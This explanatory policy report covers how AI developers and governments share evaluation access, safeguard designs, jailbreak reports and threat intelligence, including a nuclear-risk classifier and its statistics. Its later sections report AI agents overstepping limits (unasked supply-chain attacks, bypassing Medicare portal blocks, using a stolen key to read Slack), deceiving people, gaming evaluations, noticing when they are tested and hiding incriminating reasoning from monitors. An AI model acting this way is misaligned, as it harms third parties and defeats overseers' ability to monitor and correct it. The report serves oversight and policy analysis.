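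Anthropic's account does not list the indicators, but the imaginary secret metal treatment from the previous section shows how one might work. An indicator that named the treatment would reveal it. A cleared scientist could instead write one that covered every detailed question about working that metal, which would confirm nothing because the secret would be hidden among many harmless subjects. A broader indicator would protect the secret better but cause more false alarms, such as flagging metallurgists who ask innocent questions.

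Some warning signs may be too specific to disguise with any wording, so the NNSA would have to leave them off the list. The resulting classifier could have gaps that the company cannot find. The NNSA could look for these gaps by testing the finished classifier in its own classified setting, but it would again have to be vague about what it found.

### The test on invented prompts

Anthropic and the NNSA tested the classifier on synthetic (invented) prompts because real conversations, which would have been the best test, were users' private data. The NNSA supplied examples, which Anthropic used to generate harmful and harmless test prompts, more than 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the scores to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted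 the classifier, and they repeated the process.

Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96.2% accurate. It caught 94.8% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate of zero. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* initially confused the two types of error, and was later corrected to say that the other 5.2% were harmful conversations that the classifier had passed as benign. The difference matters because a missed conversation may help someone build a weapon, while a false flag affects a harmless user such as a student or a nurse.

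The three figures also show roughly what share of the test prompts were harmful. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the 5.2% of harmful prompts that were missed must equal 3.8% of all prompts. About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful and 27% harmless. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and only about 80 harmless.

Overall accuracy depends heavily on this mixture. A classifier that never flagged anything would score about 27% on Anthropic's test but close to 100% on real traffic, where almost every conversation is harmless. The 96% figure is therefore a poor guide to how the classifier performs in use, and the separate rates are much more informative.

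### False alarms when danger is rare

Even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare enough. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, where the base rate is how common the thing is. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that 10 of 10 million conversations with a model are dangerous. The classifier detects 95% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

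It will catch 9 or 10 of the dangerous conversations. It will also flag 0.1% of the other 9,999,990, or about 10,000. A flagged conversation chosen at random has roughly a 1 in 1,050 chance of being dangerous.

If *b* is the share of conversations that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is one in a million, that share depends mostly on *f*. In 10 million conversations, raising detection from 95% to 100% would catch an average of half a dangerous conversation more, while cutting the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove about 9,000 false flags.

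Anthropic's test found no false positives, but a few hundred prompts are too few to show that the false-positive rate is as low as this work requires. If the true rate is *f*, the chance that *n* harmless prompts all pass without a flag is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 150 harmless prompts and a true rate of 2%, that chance is about 5%, so a clean result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 2%. Anthropic's figures imply about 80 harmless prompts, which raises that limit to about 3.7%.

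At a 2% rate, the imaginary traffic would produce 200,000 false flags. The table extends the example to lower rates and gives the test size each would need.

| False-positive rate | False flags in 10 million conversations | Flags to check for each dangerous conversation found | Harmless test prompts needed, with no false flag, to show the rate is no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200,000 | about 21,000 | 150 |
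| 0.1% | 10,000 | about 1,050 | 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 100 | about 12 | 300,000 |
| 0.0001% | 10 | about 2 | 3 million |

These limits favor the classifier because they are based on the assumption that the test prompts are a fair sample of what people really ask. Prompts that a company generates from one agency's examples probably resemble each other more than real conversations do. Anthropic also adjusted the classifier between rounds, and its account doesn't make clear whether any of the prompts behind the final figures were also used to make those adjustments. If they were, the figures probably overstate how well the classifier performs.

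The detection rate is better supported. With about 220 harmful prompts, a result of 94.8% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 91% to 97% on prompts of the same kind. A clever attacker would write different kinds of prompts, perhaps hiding the purpose of a question or spreading it over several accounts. But someone who spends months on a weapon will have many conversations, and the classifier needs to catch only one to draw attention to the account.

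The classifier can still be useful if the company treats a flag as a reason for a second check and leaves the user alone in the meantime. Suppose, again for illustration, that the second check clears 99% of the 10,000 false flags and keeps 90% of the true ones. That leaves about 100 false flags and 8 or 9 true ones, which a small team could read in a few days. But the second check has to make different mistakes from the classifier. If both wrongly flag the same news stories, the second will clear far fewer than 99% of the false flags.

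How the company responds to a flag also determines how false flags affect users. If it blocks every flagged answer, it refuses to help one user in a thousand for no good reason. If it sends flagged conversations to reviewers instead, those users get their answers, but strangers may read what they wrote.

### What live use showed

Anthropic has deployed the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The company says real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the test prompts, but that the classifier still performed well. It has not given a detection rate, a false-positive rate or the number of flags for live use, so nobody outside the company can do the calculation above with real figures.

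The classifier made some mistakes when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons back into the news, flagging conversations that were only about those events. A second Anthropic tool, called hierarchical summarization, reviews several flagged conversations together, and with that extra context it correctly identified the exchanges as harmless. So the real false-positive rate is above zero, and it may jump whenever a crisis makes many people ask about bombs. The episode also shows that a second check can correct at least this kind of mistake.

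In Anthropic's one specific example of a correct flag, the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts from some of the company's own red teamers, who were testing Claude and didn't know the classifier was running. This was a fair blind test of whether the system worked outside the laboratory. But red teamers writing obviously alarming prompts are easier to catch than a patient engineer who wants to stay hidden, and the example doesn't show how many real attempts there are.

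### Whether chatbots matter to nuclear proliferation

Some people doubt that this testing is worth much, since a group that knows exactly how a bomb works still has to obtain the material for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) identifies two old obstacles to the spread of the bomb: fissile material is hard to acquire, and large nuclear plants are hard to hide. International inspectors already watch for both. (Their system is also called "safeguards", but the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) explains that in their field the word means the early detection of misused nuclear material or technology.) The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, partly agrees with the doubters. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) says that physical barriers and mature security arrangements substantially reduce the risks that AI poses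 to nuclear materials and facilities, which is not true of biology or cyber attacks.

OpenAI reached a similar view from its own tests in 2023. It treated information as only one of several "ingredients" of a weapon and concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough for proliferation. GPT-4 is now very old, so the finding is little guide to the quality of a current model's advice. But a weapon needs the other ingredients whichever model is used, so even flawless instructions would make almost no difference to a lone extremist with no plutonium or enriched uranium.

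A government that already has material, or a way to make it, is a more serious concern. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* warns that language models may soon replace the skilled staff that a state needs to design a bomb and conceal the work. The paper simulates several futures, from one where AI's help to weapon-builders levels off to one where it grows almost exponentially. If that help grows faster than the means of detection, outsiders become less certain about who is building what. These growth rates are assumptions, and the paper notes that little systematic research exists on language models and proliferation. It adds that AI may also help detect weapons programs, for example by searching satellite images for hidden plants or trade records for suspicious purchases.

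The NNSA's work offers some evidence that AI can speed up weapons engineering. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, the agency's administrator described Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. He wrote that the agency's scientists were using generative AI and 3D printing to develop such systems in a fraction of the usual time and cost. But these scientists are experts with laboratories and decades of classified data, so their success doesn't show that a chatbot could replace the experts. A state with a team like that would also be unwise to enter its questions into an American company's product when it could run its own model.

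Errors are another reason for doubt. In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute argues that generative AI is too inaccurate to help license nuclear plants. A weapon-builder would face the same inaccuracy, with no regulator to catch the mistakes. This argument is fair for beginners but weaker for trained engineers, who can discard bad answers and keep good ones.

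These points suggest that the classifier will rarely, if ever, prevent someone from building a bomb. It is most likely to catch people who know enough to ask good questions but lack a national programme to answer them, and there can't be many such people. The best argument for the classifier is that even one success would be worth far more than the resources it requires. That argument holds only if false alarms cause little trouble, which is another reason to want the figures from live use.

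Outsiders also can't check the central claim, that Claude might have given away something dangerous and is now less likely to, because the evidence is classified. Both Anthropic and the NNSA benefit from reporting success. The NNSA knows the secrets and confirmed the labels on the test prompts, but it also wrote the indicators and helped design the classifier, so it was partly checking its own work. Scientists with security clearances who had no part in the project could test the classifier on new harmful prompts they write themselves and publish only the detection rate.

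The false-positive rate is much easier to check, because harmless questions contain no secrets. A university's nuclear engineering department could supply thousands of coursework questions, and a hospital could add questions about radiotherapy. Anthropic could run them through the classifier and publish the result without revealing any indicators. Outsiders would need no security clearance to verify this rate, which is the most important number because it determines whether the system is practical.

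### Adoption by other developers

Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum and hoped any developer could use the project as a blueprint. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool.

No other developer appears to have announced that it has adopted the classifier. The Frontier Model Forum has a group working on nuclear risks, but the group's public description, *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, names no company that has done so. A member could be using the method without saying so publicly, since the Forum releases material on this subject only after expert review to avoid spreading dangerous information. In January 2026, however, the Forum was still describing uncertainty about which AI safeguards developers should build and deploy for nuclear risks, which suggests that its members had not agreed on this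 one.

Copying the method may also be harder than the spokesperson suggested. Another company could reuse the indicators, but it would have to measure the false-positive rate again on its own traffic, because a model that many engineers use will get different questions from one that schoolchildren use. The method also does little for models whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the classifier.

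In early 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses" of the company's products (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). A ban could end the original partnership's testing, even though the dispute wasn't about the tests, because the NNSA can't red team a model without running it.

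## What companies share with government evaluators

Besides giving government evaluators access to a model, a developer can remove the model's safeguards, let evaluators read its reasoning, explain how its filters work, share the company's own test results and lend engineers. Each of these helps evaluators find problems they would otherwise probably miss, but also reveals more of the company's confidential information.

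### The finished product

An evaluator can test a model as an ordinary customer without any agreement with the developer, even if the developer is foreign. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available to customers on 16 July 2026, and the British and American testing bodies published a joint assessment a week later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model was significantly worse at cyber attacks than the leading models. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model's weights by 27 July, so governments had a few days' notice that the release would not give the public the strongest hacking ability then available.

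Ordinary use shows what the public can get from a model with its safeguards on, but it is a poor measure of what the model can do. When Claude Fable 5 blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An evaluator who put 500 hacking questions to the product would therefore get answers from both models, with the weaker one answering the most dangerous questions.

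### Early access

Giving evaluators early access to a product lets the company fix problems before attackers can exploit them, though evaluators learn the same kinds of facts as they would by testing the released version. The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 a month later.

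Such access is often brief. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the private evaluator Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model. In a British test described below, Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into one simulated network. Testers can run many attempts at once, but if they wanted to see each result before designing the next attempt, at that pace they could finish only one in three days, compared with sixteen in the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows.

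An early copy may also differ from the product, because the developer can keep training the model or change its filters after the evaluators finish. The evaluators need to know what has changed, or they may vouch for a version that no customer uses.

### Models without their safeguards

A developer can reduce a model's safeguards by switching off the classifiers around it. The developer can also supply a "helpful-only" model, which answers requests the public version would refuse.

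One of OpenAI's own tests shows how much refusals can lower a model's score. The company gave Astra 156 questions about what had gone wrong in biology experiments, and Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment leaves out the questions that Astra declined, then Astra declined almost a quarter of them. The higher score is still partly a guess, because the declined questions, which a helpful-only model would have answered, may have been harder or easier than the rest.

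Removing a model's refusals doesn't always raise its score. When OpenAI tested how well Astra could predict the effects of changes to a human protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and a "helpful-only" version, with refusals removed, scored 0.35. On a test about which animal cells certain bat coronaviruses could enter, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, at 0.45 against 0.42. Neither version reached the level OpenAI had provisionally set as a sign of critical danger.

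Evaluators also need reduced safeguards to find out what a model will do without being asked. Before Astra's release in September 2026, UK AISI tested it with its cyber classifiers off. The testers gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet and every tool Astra used, so it could not reach anything real.

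In many runs Astra tried a supply-chain attack without being asked to, which means it tried to slip harmful code into software that the target relies on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), it completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra also created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. With the classifiers on, the testers might have learned that these safeguards worked, but not how often the model would attack a bystander without them.

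OpenAI had published a lower count from this evaluation three and a half weeks earlier, 60 of 499 runs (12%). UK AISI was still doing follow-up experiments at the time, which may explain the difference. When the testers ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. The clearer instructions prevented most of the attacks, but one attack in every 250 runs could still cause a lot of damage if a company ran thousands of such agents.

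On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported another result from models with their safeguards disabled. It had worked with the American security firm SpecterOps to build a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and had deliberately left no route through the defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

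Progress had been fast. In April, GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step attack on an easier simulated network in only 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But Zero Energy had no human defenders, UK AISI had turned off some of the Windows protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

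### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers often hide the raw text from users, but an evaluator who can read it may learn why a model did something.

In the supply-chain simulations, Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. Its reasoning showed that in some cases it had recognised the reply as automated and gone ahead anyway, though its actions alone would have suggested a misunderstanding. UK AISI also looked at a subset of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, and found that Astra had considered the limits of its task in all of them.

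The testers also had grounds to doubt their result, because Astra's reasoning often mentioned that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly identified its surroundings as simulated, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on the open internet. But UK AISI pointed out that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before causing real security incidents.

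Without this access, evaluators can lose useful comparisons, as Apollo did when it tested Astra. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting. Apollo could not compare this with the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced, because it had no access to that model's reasoning. It had to use the older GPT-5.5, whose rate was 27.7%. Because Astra so often seemed to know it was being tested, and the test was so short, Apollo concluded that low rates of bad behaviour provided little evidence about the model.

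A model's reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could lead it to write less. An evaluator who relied on the reasoning might then mistake a lack of incriminating information for good behaviour.

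### The design of the safeguards

Red teamers can attack a safeguard without knowing how it works, as a real attacker usually has to. Knowing the design saves red teamers time and helps them judge how serious a successful attack is.

According to Anthropic's account of Fable 5, the company deliberately set the model's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, such as some routine debugging, so that harmful requests would be less likely to get through. It calls these probably harmless requests a safety margin. A jailbreak that unlocks only requests in this margin gives an attacker very little. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous task, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. An outsider who gets an answer to one blocked question can't easily tell which of these three kinds of jailbreak they have found.

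Part of the dispute over the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in June was whether it had reached only borderline behaviour, as Anthropic maintained. To check that claim, the government needed to know where the company had drawn the line between borderline and dangerous behaviour, and whether that line was in the right place. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming work. Evaluators who test only whether an attack still works would miss the increase in false alarms.

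In 2025, government testers found weaknesses in safeguards when companies cooperated with them. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent and British reports on biological safeguards led OpenAI to make repairs. UK AISI also worked with Anthropic on model security and examined three Claude models for misaligned behaviour, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. By December, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems. The safeguards on every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from Britain's technology department. But the time UK AISI's red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase.

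Full details of a safeguard would also help an attacker. For Astra, OpenAI published only a summary of its internal Safeguards Report, leaving out information that might help someone bypass the safeguards.

### Internal test results

A company can measure some things that no outsider could. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding tool and had Astra redo the last turn of each in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged 34 cases as behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

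That is about one case in 1,600 tasks. An evaluator who ran 500 similar tasks would have a 73% chance of seeing no cases, and would lack the record of real work that made the tasks realistic. A government can learn far more about such rare behaviour from the company's results than from a small test of its own.

An evaluator who receives only the scores may be misled. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks this may be too high. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. In a biology test, some unfinished versions of a model used a label in the test software to work out how many answers were correct. OpenAI's staff discovered this by reading the transcripts, the full records of what the models did. The AI Security Institute, a government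 body, also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations.

### Staff and computing power

Agents can often solve harder problems if they have more time and computing power. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits changed both what agents could do and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An evaluator limited to a tenth of that would probably have recorded a failure. One run is cheap for a government, but a proper evaluation needs many runs on many tasks, often with several models.

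People who know the system can also spot faults in a test. OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used web browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours. Experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so the attack proved less than it had seemed to. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

Company engineers could do similar work for a government, such as noticing when an evaluator has connected a model to its tools incorrectly. They would also see which attacks the evaluator tries, which is a drawback if the evaluation is meant to check the company's conclusions.

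### What developers have agreed to share

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI raised to five the number of major developers whose models it could test before release, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and the White House's AI Action Plan. Besides allowing testing, the agreements are meant to give the government a clear view of international competition in AI.

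CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because NIST did not break it down by developer or depth of access. Forty quick checks of public products would reveal much less than ten long tests of models with reduced safeguards.

Anthropic made its own commitments on 30 June 2026, the day the government lifted the export controls on the company's models. The commitments cover access before release, rapid sharing of information about safeguards, resources for joint research, and a common standard for the industry. They overlap only partly with the CAISI agreements.

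| | CAISI agreements, as NIST described them in May | Anthropic's commitments in June |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | CAISI evaluates models before the public can use them | "Expanded early access" to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security |
| Reduced-safeguard models | Developers "frequently" provide them | Not mentioned |
| Safeguards | No separate promise of access | Government partners can test the safeguards before broad release, and new ones built after a jailbreak |
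| Classified testing | Supported | Not mentioned |
| After release | CAISI can go on assessing models | Anthropic notifies the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse |
| Staff and computing power | Evaluators from across government may take part | Anthropic's technical staff work alongside evaluators, with a "significant compute allocation" |
| Other developers | Agreements with five developers | Anthropic contributes tests and tools for a shared voluntary standard |

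Anthropic's promises go further on safeguards and resources, but their wording lets the company decide whether a model "materially" advances the frontier and which jailbreaks are "significant". Neither text mentions the model's written reasoning or the company's internal test results. A company can share these without announcing it, as OpenAI did when it let UK AISI read Astra's reasoning, but an evaluator that hasn't been promised access may not get it for the next model.

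### When a government test goes wrong

Deep access can also make an evaluator dangerous to other people. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. The test compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have that access too.

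OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unauthorized actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. The instructions named the systems that the agents could attack, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Most of the incidents involved Claude Mythos 5. In one case, according to the programmer Simon Willison, an agent submitted a change containing hidden malicious instructions to a software project, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed the code. Willison was surprised that the institute had let the agents onto the internet, but he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" once it had done so and turned the classifiers off.

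His criticism is fair, but closed tests have drawbacks too. If evaluators cut off the internet, they may underestimate what an attacker could do with the model. If they simulate the internet, as in the later tests of Astra, nobody outside gets hurt, but the model may detect the simulation and behave differently. They could also let agents download tools only from an approved list of sites, which would prevent many accidents but make the test somewhat less realistic. In October the institute described changes to the security of its evaluations and acknowledged that it had more work to do.

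### Misuse and jailbreak reports after release

Once a model is in use, the company sees attacks and accidents that evaluators did not think to test for. Reports of these incidents improve later tests. UK AISI designed its supply-chain test of Astra after models had attacked real open-source projects. Evaluators need such reports to test for known kinds of failure, though UK AISI acknowledged that past incidents are a poor guide to entirely new ones.

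Anthropic has promised to give the government its threat intelligence reports, which describe how people have tried to misuse its models, before it publishes them. For example, the company may see only that several accounts are asking about the same type of industrial controller, while an intelligence agency might know that a hostile group recently bought one. A few days' notice could let the agency act before publication warns the group.

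Without some measure of severity, a government will receive hundreds of trivial jailbreak reports. Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A prompt posted on a public forum that gets a model to write fraudulent emails on the first try would score high for ease and discoverability but low for capability, because weaker models can write such emails too. A secret technique that takes an expert a week but enables every kind of hacking would have nearly the opposite scores.

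A simple average might rank the two as equally serious, though most governments would worry far more about the second. In its June proposal, Anthropic did not explain how to weigh the four scores. It promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to set up a team to monitor the main reporting channels day and night.

### The Medicare portal

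Some incidents involve neither a malicious user nor a jailbreak. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when the Australian government's Medicare statistics service repeatedly blocked it. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly got around the blocks and entered non-public areas. Australian officials said it had accessed public and non-public files and written files to an internal server. They knew of no access to personal Medicare information.

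OpenAI reportedly learned of the intrusion in August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. If the August date is right, the company did not notice the intrusion for at least six weeks, then took 10 to 40 days to tell the victim.

A company has some reason to wait before reporting, because it has to work out what its agent did and a hasty report may be wrong. But the victim can use even an incomplete warning. Australian officials could have looked for the files the agent had left on their server, saved their own logs and closed the gap that let it in. Those logs are also a useful check on the company's account, because they don't depend on what the agent recorded about itself.

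The case is hard partly because the damage seems to have been small. A rule that covers only catastrophes would not have applied, although an agent that gets past the blocks on a statistics site might also get past those at a hospital. The case is also hard because the victim was a foreign government, and the American testing agreements cover what developers give to the US government.

Other victims have waited a long time too. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, reports that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip that went undetected for 72 days. He counted roughly 30 unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed between July and October 2026, and thought the true number was probably above 80. About half reached someone outside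 the company. His firm works in this field and the higher figure is his own tally, but the evidence of long delays doesn't depend on that figure.

### The voluntary practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating AI agents. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The practices draw partly on the American testing centre's experience of running secure tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

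The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set on its task, or the means of human oversight. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target, though one event can be both.

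The Medicare case probably fits the definition. The blocks belonged to the Australian government, not OpenAI, but a company that asks an agent to research medicine spending implicitly forbids it to break into a government server. The case would not count as a control incident if the agent had followed instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, even if the victim suffered the same damage, because the agencies treat actions that an adversary causes in this way as instructed.

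Much of the advice concerns prevention. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need, limiting their connections to an approved list, and assuming that they will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Operators should also place decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. After an incident, operators should preserve the model and the environment it ran in for investigators, and check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. Evaluators can use the same advice because they also run powerful models with reduced safeguards.

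The agencies ask companies to meet their existing legal reporting duties and to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with the American testing centre and the NSA. They also recommend telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. NIST is still working out what information such reports should contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

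The Mitiga co-founder's main complaint is that the practices are written for organisations that run agents, but the victims weren't running any. An American company could follow the reporting advice by telling two American agencies, while a foreign hospital had to wait for a public notice. Requiring companies to warn victims directly would fix this more simply than another report to the US government.

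A 72-hour deadline that began when the company discovered an incident would have shortened the Medicare delay by at least a week, but it would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed. Only better monitoring can do that. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all customer use in which the model operates tools.

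## What governments share with companies

Developers also need information from governments, because an agency that finds a weakness in a model can't repair it. Governments share four main kinds. Threat intelligence covers who is attempting attacks, by what means and against what targets. Test results describe what government evaluators found in a particular model. Thresholds are the levels of capability at which an agency starts to treat a model differently. Guidance specifies what a developer should block, as the NNSA's risk indicators did for nuclear questions.

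Governments seem to share test results most freely. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes frequent technical discussions with the American and British testers, and daily contact during critical phases. That work was about flaws in safeguards, which testers can usually explain to engineers without revealing state secrets.

Much less is public about threat intelligence. The closest thing to a formal channel is the clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409, which handles software flaws, not the people who exploit them. Companies often know more than governments have said publicly. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the director of the Frontier Model Forum told a House subcommittee that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents in cyber attacks. He cited reports by Google and Anthropic. An intelligence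 agency might be able to add who the attackers work for and what they plan to do next.

### Making secret material usable

The most direct way for a government to share a secret with a company is to give one of its employees a security clearance. The briefing takes place in a government-approved room, where visitors leave their phones outside and usually can't take notes away. The employee can't repeat what she heard, but she can use it to set priorities. For example, if an agency tells her that a hostile group wants help with one type of industrial controller, she could ask the safeguards team to review its filters for a dozen types, including that one, without revealing which one mattered.

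This wastes some of the team's time, and it works only if the right person has a clearance. The US normally grants clearances only to citizens, which rules out many AI engineers, and a small developer may have no cleared staff. Hickok (2026) warned in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that developers without a clearance may not even learn how their own models scored on the government's cyber benchmark.

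An agency can give a company a summary of its intelligence that leaves out the source. If the agency learned about a group by reading the group's messages, the summary might list only the email domains the group uses to open accounts. The company can search for those domains the same day. But it can't tell whether the list comes from an intercepted message or an analyst's guess, so it doesn't know whether to close the accounts or just watch them. The agency can help by saying how confident it is in the list, which reveals little about the source.

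### The classified cyber threshold

A summary works less well for the NSA's threshold for covered frontier models, because the developer needs the details that the agency wants to hide. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark (Breaking Defense, 2026). A company can't refuse to have its model labeled as covered, though it can decline to hand the model over. DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the NSA wants access to all AI models, so many companies may face this.

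Suppose a model completes 53 of 100 secret hacking tasks and the threshold is 50. The NSA tells the developer only that the model is covered. The developer doesn't know whether its model passed the threshold by three tasks or by forty, or whether the tasks involved web browsers or power stations. The result may also be partly due to chance. If the model's true success rate on such tasks is 53%, it would fall below the threshold on about one in four fresh sets of 100 tasks.

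The developer can't sensibly retrain the model to get below the threshold. Making the model worse at security work in general would hurt customers who use it to repair software, and the developer wouldn't know when the model had become weak enough. Public tests are a poor guide. Claude Mythos Preview completed every task in CyBench, a widely used public test of hacking, according to Meserole, so a more capable model couldn't score any higher.

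A developer can improve its safeguards without knowing the test. Stricter classifiers and checks on customers' identities would reduce misuse whatever the model's score. But without knowing which abilities worried the NSA, the developer can't target them, so it will probably block more harmless security work than it needs to. The benchmark assesses capabilities, and the order doesn't specify whether good safeguards affect the designation.

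The verdict alone is fairly useful for release planning, because the developer then knows to allow time for the 30-day review. A developer can also ask for an early determination or assume that every new flagship model will be covered.

A developer that asked often enough could also work out roughly where the threshold is. It could submit several versions of a model with different scores on its own hacking test. If that test tracked the NSA's closely, each verdict could halve the possible range for the threshold, and five verdicts would narrow it to about a thirtieth of its original width. An agency that wants to protect the threshold therefore has a reason to limit early requests, although the order invites developers to make them.

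The order directs the agencies to share their assessments "as appropriate". It doesn't specify whether an assessment includes reasons and sample tasks or only a score, how soon the developer should get it, or whether staff without security clearances may read it. It is also unclear who decides, because the order makes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for sharing, but a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) treats it as the NSA director's decision. The White House's unpublished framework may settle these points, but Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* noted that the White House had not explained how it would report findings.

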